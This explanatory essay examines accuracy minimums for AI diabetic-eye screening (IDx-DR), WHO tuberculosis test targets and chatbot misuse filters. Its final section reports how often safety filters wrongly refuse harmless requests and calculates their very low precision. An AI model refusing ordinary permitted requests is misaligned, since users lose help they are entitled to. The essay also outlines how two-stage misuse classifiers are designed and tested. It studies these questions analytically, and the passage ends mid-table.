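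Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and treatment works best if it starts early. But fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary clinic take two photographs of each eye and get an answer within seconds. If the software detects "more than mild" disease, the patient should see an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient should be tested again later.

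### The trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. The staff who took photographs for the software, IDx-DR, had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took pictures of the same eyes, covering more than twice as much of the retina. Three readers at an independent centre in Wisconsin graded these pictures without seeing the software's results. The company behind IDx-DR paid for the trial, but an outside firm kept the software locked until the trial ended.

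For 819 participants, there was both a grading and an answer from the software.

| | Software detects disease | Software detects none |
|---|---|---|
| 198 with more than mild disease | 173 | 25 |
| 621 without | 65 | 556 |

These counts give a recall of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. In the main analysis, which corrected the specificity for how some participants were recruited, recall was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded the targets of 85% for recall and 82.5% for specificity. The University of Iowa (2018) repeated this in its announcement.

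### What "exceeded" means

The recall estimate of 87.2% is above 85%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. A system with a true recall of 83% could easily have produced the same result. There is no such doubt about specificity, because its interval starts at 88.3%, well above 82.5%.

In the trial's formal test, the data had to refute two null hypotheses, that recall was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%. The higher values, 85% and 82.5%, were the alternative hypotheses, which the planners used to calculate how many participants they needed. With 149 diseased participants, a system with a true recall of 85% would have at least an 85% chance of passing.

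| | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Value the test had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Target discussed with the FDA | 85% | 82.5% |
| Estimate | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 81.8% | 88.3% |

The software detected 173 of the 198 diseased participants. By the exact binomial calculation, 161 detections (81%) would have been enough to rule out a recall of 75%, but ruling out 85% would have taken 179 (90%). So the trial showed that recall is above 75% and probably above 80%, but not that it is above 85%.

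The FDA's decision summary, which the consulting firm Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*, calls 85% and 82.5% "performance thresholds", which could mean the estimates or their lower limits. A later paper on a handheld version of the system, *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024), puts the FDA's thresholds at 80% for both metrics, with allowances of 5 points for recall and 2.5 for specificity. Subtracting the allowances gives 75% and 77.5% again, so the earlier and later papers disagree about the target but agree about the values a trial has to rule out.

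The difference mattered for the handheld version. Its recall per eye was 79.6%, with a lower limit of 75.1%. It passed, although 79.6% is below both the 85% in the first paper and the 80% in the second.

According to the 2024 paper, the thresholds came from an FDA-led Delphi process, in which experts give their opinions over several rounds until they largely agree. Neither paper shows how many people would lose their sight at a recall of 75% or 85%.

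### Missing gradings and human performance

The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 participants, so Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the 2018 results as if every missing grading had contradicted the software. Recall fell to 80.7% (interval 76.7% to 84.2%). They conclude that the system would still have passed. That is true for a floor of 75%, but the system would have missed the 85% target.

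Even the margin above 75% is doubtful. The calculation can have included at most 238 people with the disease, and an exact confidence interval for 80.7% of so few people starts at about 75%, so the published interval looks too narrow. The FDA's summary reports the same percentages but describes the scenario differently, with 35 missing gradings and all 35 people assumed to have the disease.

Doctors' performance could be another basis for a floor. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. A system with a recall above 75% would find a larger share of cases than any of these groups, so the comparison gives some support to the 75% floor but no particular reason to choose 85%. The studies also involved different patients, one of them dates from 1993, and recall alone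 doesn't show how many healthy people the doctors would have referred.

The handheld trial has a fairer comparison, because the Wisconsin readers also graded the same photographs that the software received.

| | Recall per eye | Specificity per eye |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 79.6% | 88.4% |
| Expert readers | 67.2% | 99.8% |

The readers would have failed the recall requirement, but among 1,000 healthy eyes they would have raised about 2 false alarms, against 116 for the software. They were applying a stricter threshold, and their recall might have been higher if they had flagged every doubtful eye. The table doesn't show whether the readers or the software are better at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones.

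Recall also depends on how the true diagnosis is decided. The software found 79.6% of the diseased eyes when readers made the diagnosis from the better pictures and a scan of the retina, but 97.3% when they graded only the handheld camera's photographs, because disease outside the photographed area no longer counted as a miss. A 2025 review, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's recall was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. The system would meet a requirement of 85% only under the first set.

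### Why there is no minimum precision

In the 2018 trial the software flagged 238 people, of whom 173 had the disease, so its precision was 73%. Recruitment had raised this figure, because partway through the trial the organisers began to look for people with poorly controlled blood sugar to be sure of enough cases. Among the 500 analysed participants who joined without this selection, 19% had the disease, and at that base rate the precision would be about 69%.

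At a base rate of 5%, a recall of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% would give a precision of 33%. A system that only just met the minimums of 75% recall and 77.5% specificity would have a precision of 15%.

Precision depends on how common the disease is among a clinic's patients, so if a regulator required a precision of 70%, the same system could pass in some clinics and fail in others. A company could also pass more easily by recruiting sicker people for its trial. Recall and specificity vary less between clinics. The FDA's rules for this type of device require companies to report precision with a confidence interval, but they set no minimum for precision, recall or specificity, so companies and the FDA settle the minimums in discussions about each trial.

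Low precision is tolerable here because a patient who gets a false alarm sees an eye specialist, who can correct the mistake before any treatment. People with diabetes should see one every year anyway.

For missed cases, the FDA relies partly on repeat tests, since the disease progresses slowly. But the software's errors may not be independent from one test to the next. In a separate study, 24 people each went through the whole procedure ten times, and 23 of them got the same answer every time. A patient whom the software misses today would probably be missed again tomorrow, so next year's test helps mainly if the disease has become easier to see by then.

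The severity of the missed cases is more reassuring. The software flagged 37 of the 38 people whose retinal photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so nearly all of the 25 misses were at an earlier stage. But scans can reveal swelling at the centre of the retina that photographs don't show, and the software missed 3 of the 19 people who had it.

### When the software rejects a photograph

Before making a diagnosis, IDx-DR checks whether the photographs are sharp, well exposed and show the right part of the retina. This check assesses reliability for a single case, much as a language model does when it declines a question. If the photographs fail, the operator can try up to three times, then widen the pupils with eye drops and try up to three more times.

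Of the 852 participants with a complete grading, 33 still had no usable photographs, so the answer rate was 96.1%. Ten of the 33 had more than mild disease, and the results depend on how one counts them.

| Treatment of the 33 unreadable cases | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Count them as errors | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| Count them as referrals | 88.0% | 86.3% |

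The FDA says in its summary that clinics should retest or refer these patients. If a clinic refers them all, the third row describes its results, and the unreadable photographs lead to 23 unnecessary referrals but no missed cases. If it sends them home with no further test, its recall is 83.2%. The published recall of 87.4% is the same for both clinics.

In the handheld trial, the same choice mattered more. Counting unreadable eyes as errors lowered recall from 79.6% to 64.5%, or 220 of 341 diseased eyes. This count is pessimistic, because the software referred patients with unreadable eyes to a specialist.

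The figure of 220 is also hard to reconcile with a recall of 79.6%. The paper reports 311 diseased eyes with readable photographs, and 220 hits among them would be a recall of 71%, which is below the floor. The main analysis used a resampling method that raised the share of severe cases, but that could not by itself produce 79.6%, because recall was only 77% even on eyes with sight-threatening disease (46 of 60).

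### Results outside the trials

A German field study had far more unreadable cases. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covers 875 patients examined with the system at a diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. The system gave a result for only 63.4% of them. Staff could not take a full set of photographs for 10.5%, and the software rejected the photographs of another 26.1%.

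The study did not allow eye drops or a second attempt after the software rejected a photograph. In the American trial, 64.7% of participants succeeded at the first attempt, so the two groups may have been about equally hard to photograph. The trial's 96% answer rate depended on retakes and eye drops, so a busy clinic that skips them is unlikely to match it.

The patients without a result differed systematically from those with one. Their average age was over 60, against 46. Of 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% lacked a full set of photographs. Among patients with a result, IDx-DR identified severe disease with a recall of 94.4% and a specificity of 90.5%. Both figures fell when Hunfeld and colleagues included the patients without a result.

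The software also rated the disease as more severe than the examining ophthalmologist did in 41% of the patients it could assess, and as less severe in 5%. Overestimating severity is safer for the patient than underestimating it. But the hospital has an ophthalmologist on site only once a week, so unnecessary referrals take appointments from patients who need them.

*Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins clinics, which referred people when the AI gave either a positive result or no result. AI screening was associated with more at-risk patients going to an eye specialist. Seeing a specialist matters as much as recall, because finding the disease doesn't help a patient who never gets treated.

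*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) reports that another system had a precision of 71.4% in Liberia, close to IDx-DR's 73%. But that system's specificity was 99.7%, and the published figures imply that fewer than one person in a hundred had disease that needed a referral. IDx-DR's recall and specificity would give a precision of about 7% in that population.

*AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) tested a system called DAIRET on 1,051 patients. For retinopathy of any severity, its recall was 59.5% and its precision 40.6%. Detecting retinopathy of any severity is harder than the task in the IDx-DR trial because it includes the mildest cases, so a recall below 75% here does not mean that DAIRET would have failed that trial.

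### Later devices and borrowed targets

The FDA's goals vary by device. It cleared a competing system, AEYE-DS, in 2022 with goals of 82% for recall and 87% for specificity, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. The reported results were 93.0% and 91.4%, which match 53 of 57 people with the disease and 370 of 405 without it being correctly identified. The exact lower confidence limits are about 83% and 88%, so AEYE-DS exceeds both goals even under the stricter reading, which IDx-DR's recall did not satisfy.

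Innolitics also reports that specificity fell slightly short of its goal when AEYE-DS used two photographs per eye instead of one. The manufacturer argued in its submission that this posed no risk because recall was high. If the FDA accepted that argument, it treated the specificity goal as less binding than the recall goal.

The main comparison for version 2.3 of IDx-DR was with the previous version, on data from the original trial. Innolitics found no separate minimum values. Comparing an update with the previous version is practical, but if each update is slightly worse than the last, performance could eventually fall well below the original result unless updates are also compared with a fixed minimum.

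*Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (December 2025) describes the current expectation as a "lower bound of 80%" for both recall and specificity, judged against the strictest type of reference standard. If this refers to the lower confidence limit, the original IDx-DR result meets it, with lower limits of 81.8% for recall and 88.3% for specificity, but the handheld version does not, because its lower limit for recall is 75.1%. The paper also reports a test of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on a public set of retinal photographs. At a threshold chosen to meet the bound for recall, its specificity was only 63%.

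Abràmoff and colleagues have an argument for accepting the handheld version's lower recall. They multiply recall by the answer rate and by the share of patients who have access to the test:

share of cases found = recall × answer rate × access

Recall times answer rate estimates the share of cases each system finds, which is 0.872 × 0.961 = 0.838 for the original system and 0.815 × 0.958 = 0.781 for the handheld one. The handheld system finds more cases overall if it reaches at least 1.07 times as many patients. That seems plausible, because its camera is cheaper and many clinics already own one, and only about 15% of Americans with diabetes have regular eye examinations, according to a cited study. The argument is weaker for patients who would otherwise have used the better camera or seen a specialist, since they would get a less sensitive test.

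Other researchers have treated the 2018 targets as official requirements. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020) calls cut-offs of 85% and 82.5% "mandated" by the FDA, although the FDA's rules for these devices contain no such numbers. A Spanish study, *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (2025), also used them as its benchmark. Its system had lower limits of 88.1% and 89.5%, so the study demonstrated a recall above 85%, which the IDx-DR trial had not, though the two used different reference standards.

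### Europe requires a declaration

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". Companies must state the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum for recall, specificity or any other metric. The Act as adopted in 2024 classifies AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an assessment by an outside body, and devices in IDx-DR's European risk class do.

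A declared recall of 87% would be less informative to a buyer than it seems, because Article 15 doesn't specify whether the figure should be an estimate or a lower confidence limit, or whether it should include patients whose photographs the software rejected. The FDA's rules also don't set a minimum recall, but they require confidence intervals and a description of the patients and clinics in the trial.

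Technical standards could settle some of these questions. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed that date, and the Commission cited the delay when it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the postponement had become law. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. The 2024 Act placed medical devices in the second group.

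## Tuberculosis screening: minimum and optimal values

In 2023 an estimated 10.8 million people developed tuberculosis, but health services recorded only 8.2 million cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes accuracy targets for screening tests that could find the unrecorded patients, most recently in *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025). The FDA discussed its targets for IDx-DR with one company, whereas WHO's targets cover every kind of screening test, including blood tests, cough recordings and software that reads chest X-rays.

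Each target has a minimum and an optimal value. WHO expects a new test to meet all the minimum values and as many of the optimal ones as possible, though it calls the criteria indicative rather than absolute.

The first targets appeared in WHO's *High priority target product profiles for new tuberculosis diagnostics* (2014). Specialists drafted them from published studies and interviews, revised them over several rounds, and presented them to doctors and national tuberculosis programmes. For a simple first test, the minimum was 90% recall and 70% specificity, and the optimal values were 95% and 80%. *Guidance for Studies Evaluating the Accuracy of Tuberculosis Triage Tests* (Nathavitharana, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a test for people who come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors. Roughly 5% to 15% of clinic patients with symptoms have tuberculosis.

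### Ninety patients and 2,970 false alarms

The disease is much rarer in the general population. Suppose a health service gives a test that just meets the 2014 minimum to 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people with tuberculosis | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 people without | 2,970 | 6,930 |

The precision is 90 / 3,060, or 3%. As with IDx-DR, low precision is tolerable here because patients have a second examination before any treatment. WHO advises in *Recommendations for tools for systematic screening for TB disease* that a diagnostic test should follow every positive screening result. The diagnostic test is usually Xpert, an automated test for the bacterium's genetic material in sputum, the mucus that patients cough up. Most false alarms therefore lead to one unnecessary sputum test.

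The screening test also saves money, because 6,940 people no longer get an Xpert test. van’t Hoog, Cobelens and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Triage Test Characteristics to Improve the Cost-Effectiveness of the Xpert MTB/RIF*, put the cost of Xpert in Uganda at $19.23 per person. Testing all 10,000 people with Xpert would cost about $192,000. With a $5 screening test first, the total would be about $109,000, but the service would miss the 10 patients the screening test did not flag.

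Low precision is still a problem because the confirming test also makes mistakes. *Diagnosing Tuberculosis* (Abdulgader, Okunola and colleagues, 2022) reports a recall of 88% and a specificity of 96% for the newer version, Xpert Ultra. If its errors are independent of the screening test's errors, it would confirm 79 of the 90 real cases and wrongly confirm 119 of the 2,970 false alarms. Only 40% of the people with two positive results would have tuberculosis. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, that share would be 88%.

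### Three kinds of test

By 2025, WHO wanted tests that could screen whole communities, because about half of the tuberculosis that surveys find there is in people who report no symptoms. Its experts began with two targets for the screening process as a whole:

- screening and confirmation together should find at least 60% of the people with tuberculosis
- at least 5% of the people referred for confirmation should have it

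The second target is a precision of at least 5%. WHO chose this figure because researchers have evaluated the confirming tests on groups with about that base rate. The minimum values should achieve these targets where 1% of people have the disease, and the optimal values where 0.25% do.

The modellers fixed either recall or specificity and calculated the other. For example, if 10,000 people are screened and 1% have tuberculosis, a test with 90% recall finds 90 of the 100 patients. To reach a precision of 5%, it can raise at most 19 false alarms per patient found, or 1,710 in total, which requires a specificity of about 83%. WHO set the minimum at 80%, which gives a precision slightly below the 5% target.

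The revised profile has separate values for three kinds of test. The precision figures below follow from WHO's values. For the sensitive first test, they include a second screening step by chest X-ray, for which WHO assumes 85% recall and 70% specificity.

| Kind of test | Minimum recall and specificity | Precision at a 1% base rate | Optimal recall and specificity | Precision at a 0.25% base rate |
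|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate test used alone | 90%, 80% | 4.3% | 95%, 95% | 4.5% |
| Sensitive test before a second screening test | 90%, 60% | 6.0% | 95%, 85% | 4.3% |
| Highly specific test used alone | 60%, 98% | 23% | 70%, 98% | 8.1% |

Even when precision is close to the 5% target, a substantial share of diagnoses are wrong. In WHO's illustration of the accurate test, 10 of 1,000 people have tuberculosis. The tests lead to 12 diagnoses but find only 8 of the 10 patients, so 4 of the diagnoses must be wrong.

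If the confirming test has a recall of 88%, screening needs a recall of about 68% to find 60% of patients overall. WHO made an exception for the highly specific test, whose minimum recall of 60% is too low for this. As with the handheld version of IDx-DR, wider access could make up for the lower recall, but the test would have to reach one and a half times as many people to find as many patients as a test with 90% recall. *WHO target product profile for TB detection at peripheral settings* (Kohli, Korobitsyn and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that lower accuracy can be acceptable in diagnostic tests if more people can get them.

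The experts also voted on the values, and consensus required 80% agreement. Only 72% accepted the draft minimum specificity of 50% for the sensitive first test, and the group raised it to 60% to avoid the cost of extra follow-up tests. The group also raised the minimum recall for the highly specific test from 50% to 60%, after 68% had accepted the lower value. The final values are therefore based on both calculation and judgement about acceptable costs and missed cases.

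*Host-response-based gene signatures for tuberculosis diagnosis* cites another proposal that sets a minimum precision, this one for tests that predict who will develop tuberculosis. The proposal requires a precision above 5.8% when 2% of people develop the disease within two years. At that rate, a test has a precision of 5.8% if its recall and specificity are both 75%, the minimum values that WHO had described for such tests.

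### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A health service can also derive a threshold from the harm that each error causes. Let p be the probability that a person has tuberculosis, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, both measured against the right decision. The average cost of each choice is:

- flagging the person: (1 − p) × C_FP
- not flagging the person: p × C_FN

Flagging costs less when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

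p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The reasoning is the same as for a language model that may decline a question. If a false alarm costs $20 and a miss costs $1,980, the service should refer anyone whose probability of tuberculosis is above 1%.

The harm from a missed case, both to the patient and to anyone the patient infects, is much harder to estimate than the cost of a sputum test. It depends on how soon the patient has another chance to be diagnosed. In van't Hoog and colleagues' model, undiagnosed patients return after three months unless they have died or recovered.

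Decision curve analysis avoids choosing a single cost by comparing the options over a range of thresholds. Compared with referring nobody, a test saves C_FN for each true positive and costs C_FP for each false positive. Dividing the total by C_FN and by the number of people n gives the net benefit. If t is the probability threshold from the formula above, then C_FP / C_FN = t / (1 − t), so:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

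Analysts recount the true and false positives at each threshold for a model that estimates probabilities, but a yes-or-no test has the same counts at every threshold. The table gives the net benefit of a test at the 2014 minimum per 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. A net benefit of 60 is as good as finding 60 patients with no false alarms.

| Threshold | False alarms as costly as one miss | Refer everyone | Refer those the test flags | Refer nobody |
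|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 90 | 87 | 0 |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | −102 | 29 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | −421 | −66 | 0 |

The test is the best option if a miss is between 33 and 693 times as bad as a false alarm. These limits correspond to thresholds of 2.9% (the test's precision) and 0.14% (the share of unflagged people who are ill). WHO's 5% target can be interpreted the same way. At 5% precision, screening is better than referring nobody if a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

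The formula leaves out the cost of the screening test. WHO's highest acceptable price for the accurate test is $3, and at that price, screening 10,000 people costs $30,000. If a miss costs $1,980, including the cost of testing lowers the net benefit at the 1% threshold from 60 to about 45.

The acceptable recall can also differ between countries. Van't Hoog and colleagues modelled a $5 test that found 95% of the cases Xpert would find, with a specificity of 75%. They calculated the cost of each additional year of healthy life saved by giving everyone Xpert instead. In Uganda this was $491, just above the country's limit of $487 under a common WHO guideline. In India it was $662, well below the limit of $1,489. By this guideline, a recall of 95% was borderline in Uganda and too low in India, where giving everyone Xpert was the better choice.

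### Between two floors

X-ray software usually gives each image a score, and the health service chooses the threshold above which it refers people. Raising the threshold lowers recall and raises specificity, so a minimum recall sets the highest usable threshold and a minimum specificity sets the lowest.

Suppose recall is at least 90% at every threshold up to 52, and specificity is at least 70% at every threshold of 48 or above. The service can then use any threshold from 48 to 52. If recall instead dropped below 90% at a threshold of 45, no threshold would meet both requirements, and the service would need a better model, a second test or different requirements.

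*Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort* shows how narrow the interval can be. Researchers in five countries tested 1,392 people who had coughed for at least two weeks, 303 of whom had tuberculosis. They compared the X-ray program CAD4TB version 7 with two blood tests, Xpert Host Response and C-reactive protein (CRP), and set each test's threshold for a recall of 90%.

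| Test | Specificity at 90% recall | 2014 minimum (70%) | 2025 minimum, used alone (80%) | 2025 minimum, before a second test (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB | 70.3% | Met | Missed | Met |
| Xpert Host Response | 65.1% | Missed | Missed | Met |
| CRP | 49.7% | Missed | Missed | Missed |

CAD4TB met the 2014 minimum by only 0.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals are about 86% to 93% for its recall and 67% to 73% for its specificity, so the study doesn't establish that the program meets either minimum. No threshold in these data has lower confidence limits that meet both minimums.

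### What a ceiling stands for

A maximum recall or precision is harder to justify than a minimum, because finding more patients without raising more false alarms harms nobody. When people set a maximum, it is usually because of some other limit.

One is the capacity for follow-up tests. Nathavitharana and colleagues cite a simulation based on South African data in which reading X-rays by computer before Xpert raised the number of patients a clinic could test from 45 to 113 a day. If Xpert capacity was the limit, the software could refer at most 40% of those patients. A programme that screens 10,000 people at a 1% base rate but can do only 1,000 confirming tests can refer only 10%. A test at the 2014 minimum would refer 3,060 people, and one at the 2025 minimum for an accurate test would refer 2,070. With either test, the programme would have to raise the threshold and accept a lower recall.

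Funding cuts can also shrink this capacity. *Projected population level impact and cost-effectiveness of clinic and community-based tuberculosis screening* cites a South African government estimate that cuts would reduce the number of people tested in 2025 by 580,000.

Setting a maximum for recall can also keep precision from falling too far. In the prostate cancer data from Monaghan and colleagues, lowering the cut-off from 0.08 to 0.05 found 8 more cancers but caused about 216 more false alarms, or 27 for each extra cancer. That is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than 27 times as bad as a false alarm.

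Errors in the reference diagnosis limit the accuracy a study can measure. Suppose a perfect detector examined 10,000 people, 2,200 of them ill, and researchers used Xpert Ultra alone to decide who had tuberculosis. Ultra would miss 264 patients and wrongly label 312 healthy people as ill. The detector would correctly leave those 312 people unflagged, but the researchers would count them as missed cases, so the detector's measured recall would be only 86%. If only 1% of the people were ill, measured recall would fall to 18%.

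Nathavitharana and colleagues recommend culturing the bacterium in a laboratory as the main reference, but culture also misses patients. In *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis*, four participants had a negative Xpert result or couldn't cough up a sample. Researchers confirmed their tuberculosis only after inducing them to produce sputum for culture. If software had flagged their X-rays, a study that counted them as healthy would have wrongly recorded false alarms.

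A similar limit applies when experts label images by eye. If two experts disagree on 10% of images, a model's average agreement with the two cannot exceed 95%.

A result above such a limit is a reason to check the test data, but it doesn't mean that a lower score would be safer. Abdulgader and colleagues note that large public image collections helped developers to train X-ray software. If the test set includes images from those collections, or other images of the same patients, the software may partly be recognising images or patients from its training data.

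### X-ray software and the WHO minimum

Nathavitharana and colleagues cite a review of software that reads X-rays, in which recall ranged from 47% to 100% and specificity from 23% to 94%. Abdulgader and colleagues reported in 2022 that the most promising programs, qXR version 2 and CAD4TB version 6, exceeded both 2014 minimums. But *Evaluation of the Xpert MTB Host Response assay*, a 2024 study, states that no triage test met WHO's targets. These conclusions may differ partly because the later study also counts practical requirements, and X-ray software needs expensive equipment.

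*Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* compared two versions of CAD4TB in South Africa and Lesotho. Version 7 performed significantly better than version 6, but the researchers describe it only as "closer" to WHO's recommended values.

How researchers choose the threshold also affects what a study can show. Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, evaluated another program on 1,890 X-rays and chose a threshold at which recall matched WHO's target. Because they chose the threshold to match the target, the recall on those images is not evidence that the program meets it. The specificity is still informative, but researchers need to check the recall on new patients. Nathavitharana and colleagues therefore say that researchers should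 fix thresholds before a late-stage study begins.

Some researchers still use the old values. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*, a review from March 2026, says that WHO "mandates" 90% recall and 70% specificity. *Head-to-head evaluation of host blood biomarkers for point-of-care TB triage*, a study of blood tests published in July, uses the revised minimum of 90% recall and 60% specificity for a test before a second screening step. A test with 90% recall and 65% specificity would fail the review's standard but pass the later study's.

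### Moving a threshold to another site

A threshold that works in a clinic may be wrong for a village, even if the costs of errors are the same. The probability that a person is ill depends on the X-ray score and on the base rate:

odds after the X-ray = odds before the X-ray × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a score is how common the score is among ill people divided by how common it is among healthy people. Suppose a clinic and a village both want to refer anyone whose probability of tuberculosis is above 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49. If the clinic's base rate is 10%, the odds before the X-ray are 1 to 9, so a likelihood ratio of 0.18 is enough. The clinic should therefore refer people even if their score is five times as common among healthy people as among ill people. If the village's base rate is 1%, the likelihood ratio has to be about 2.

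In the study in South Africa and Lesotho, both versions of CAD4TB performed worse on older people and on people who had previously had tuberculosis, and results varied between X-ray machines. The appropriate threshold differed between patient groups and between the two software versions, so keeping the old threshold after an update could lower recall or raise the number of false alarms, even if the new version is better.

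Setting a separate threshold for each group can keep recall at 90% in all of them, but it doesn't help the software tell old scars from active disease. For people with previous tuberculosis, reaching that recall may require a threshold so low that specificity falls below the minimum. Their interval can then be empty even if the interval for all patients together is not. In Somwe and colleagues' study, almost a quarter of participants had a history of tuberculosis.

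Setting a threshold locally also requires data that screening programmes rarely collect. Nathavitharana and colleagues suggest including about 100 people with tuberculosis to estimate recall reasonably precisely. If 1% of the population being screened has tuberculosis, researchers would have to give confirmatory tests to around 10,000 people to find that many, including people with low X-ray scores.

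*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, a study in Uganda, examined whether thresholds based on age and sex would improve the program qXR. The researchers asked for sputum only from people who scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they had to make assumptions about tuberculosis among the others.

Those assumptions can change the result considerably. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 people score above 0.1, and 80 of them have tuberculosis. If nobody tests the other 8,000, recall at that threshold appears to be 100%. If one in 400 of those untested people has tuberculosis, the screening missed 20 cases and recall is 80%. A programme could test a random sample of the low scorers, but to show at 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, it would need to test about 2,700 of them and find no cases.

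## Misuse filters: how low precision may fall

Misuse filters are classifiers that screen chatbot conversations for dangerous requests, such as for help with biological weapons. These requests are presumably much rarer than tuberculosis, so low precision is hard to avoid. A user whose harmless question is flagged may get no answer, whereas a healthy person whom X-ray software flags for tuberculosis gets another test.

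### Published figures

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-tier filter for ChatGPT agent, a chatbot released in July 2025 that can browse websites and run programs. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the response. The reasoning model checks for help with weapons and for detailed help with risky "dual-use" work, meaning research that has peaceful uses but could also contribute to a weapon.

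| Tier | Positives | Test data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier | Anything about biology | Typical traffic with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weapons help and risky dual-use help | Deliberately hard cases labelled by biology experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set a minimum only for the first tier, where it chose a threshold with at least 95% recall. That minimum applies to recognising whether content is about biology, not whether it is dangerous, and the card contains no calculation linking it to a level of risk. The card summarises a longer internal report, which may contain other limits.

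The monitor's test results are a poor guide to its performance in ordinary use, because the test set included harmful conversations that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases that are difficult even for experts. If half of the test examples were harmful, the monitor wrongly flagged 46% of the harmless ones. Everyday biology questions should be much easier to classify.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the newest of these documents, describes a similar filter for the company's most capable widely released model. The first tier now has several classifiers, and any one of them can send a conversation to the second tier. The card also reports a test in which SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks, measured how often the model and its safeguards together refused two kinds of request.

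| | GPT-5.6 Sol (previous model) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that should be refused | 66.2% refused | 82.9% refused |
| Benign requests | 1.0% refused | 4.7% refused |

The first row is recall and the second is the false alarm rate. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 biology requests are harmful. Astra would refuse about 17 more harmful requests than the previous model, but it would also refuse about 3,700 more harmless ones, or roughly 220 for each additional harmful request.

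Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the company's misuse filter refused 0.38% of production traffic and required 23% more computation, which limited its usefulness. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* gives 0.05% for the new version and calls this the false positive rate.

The 0.05% figure is a refusal rate, which includes correct refusals, but it differs little from the false-positive rate when harmful requests are rare. At that rate, the filter refuses 50 of every 100,000 exchanges. If only one of those 100,000 exchanges is harmful, at least 49 of the refusals are false alarms, so the filter's precision is at most 2%, even with perfect recall.

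### One harmful conversation in 100,000

Suppose a filter has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and one conversation in 100,000 is harmful. In 100 million conversations, it catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones but also flags about 100,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 950 / 100,950, or about 0.9%.

Even if the filter caught all 1,000 harmful conversations, its precision would rise only to about 1%. To reach 50% precision at the original recall, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 harmless conversations.

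Developers can measure a filter's false alarms on ordinary traffic, because nearly all of it is harmless. But they would have to search about 10 million conversations to find 100 harmful ones for a recall test. They therefore test recall mainly on examples they have written or selected, which may differ from real harmful requests.

### What a second stage changes

Anthropic's new filter also has two stages. According to United Nations University, the first flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and only those go to the second, which uses more compute. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate more false alarms because the exchanges it flags go to a better classifier instead of being refused.

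Suppose the filter in the example gets a second stage with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, and blocks a conversation only if both stages flag it. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply. The combined recall is 95% × 90% = 85.5%, and the combined false alarm rate is 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%.

But the errors are unlikely to be independent. Both stages may flag a student's question about how anthrax spreads, for the same reason. The second stage might have a false alarm rate of 1% on ordinary conversations but 30% on the harmless ones that the first stage flags. The table shows the results for 100 million conversations.

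| Filter | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
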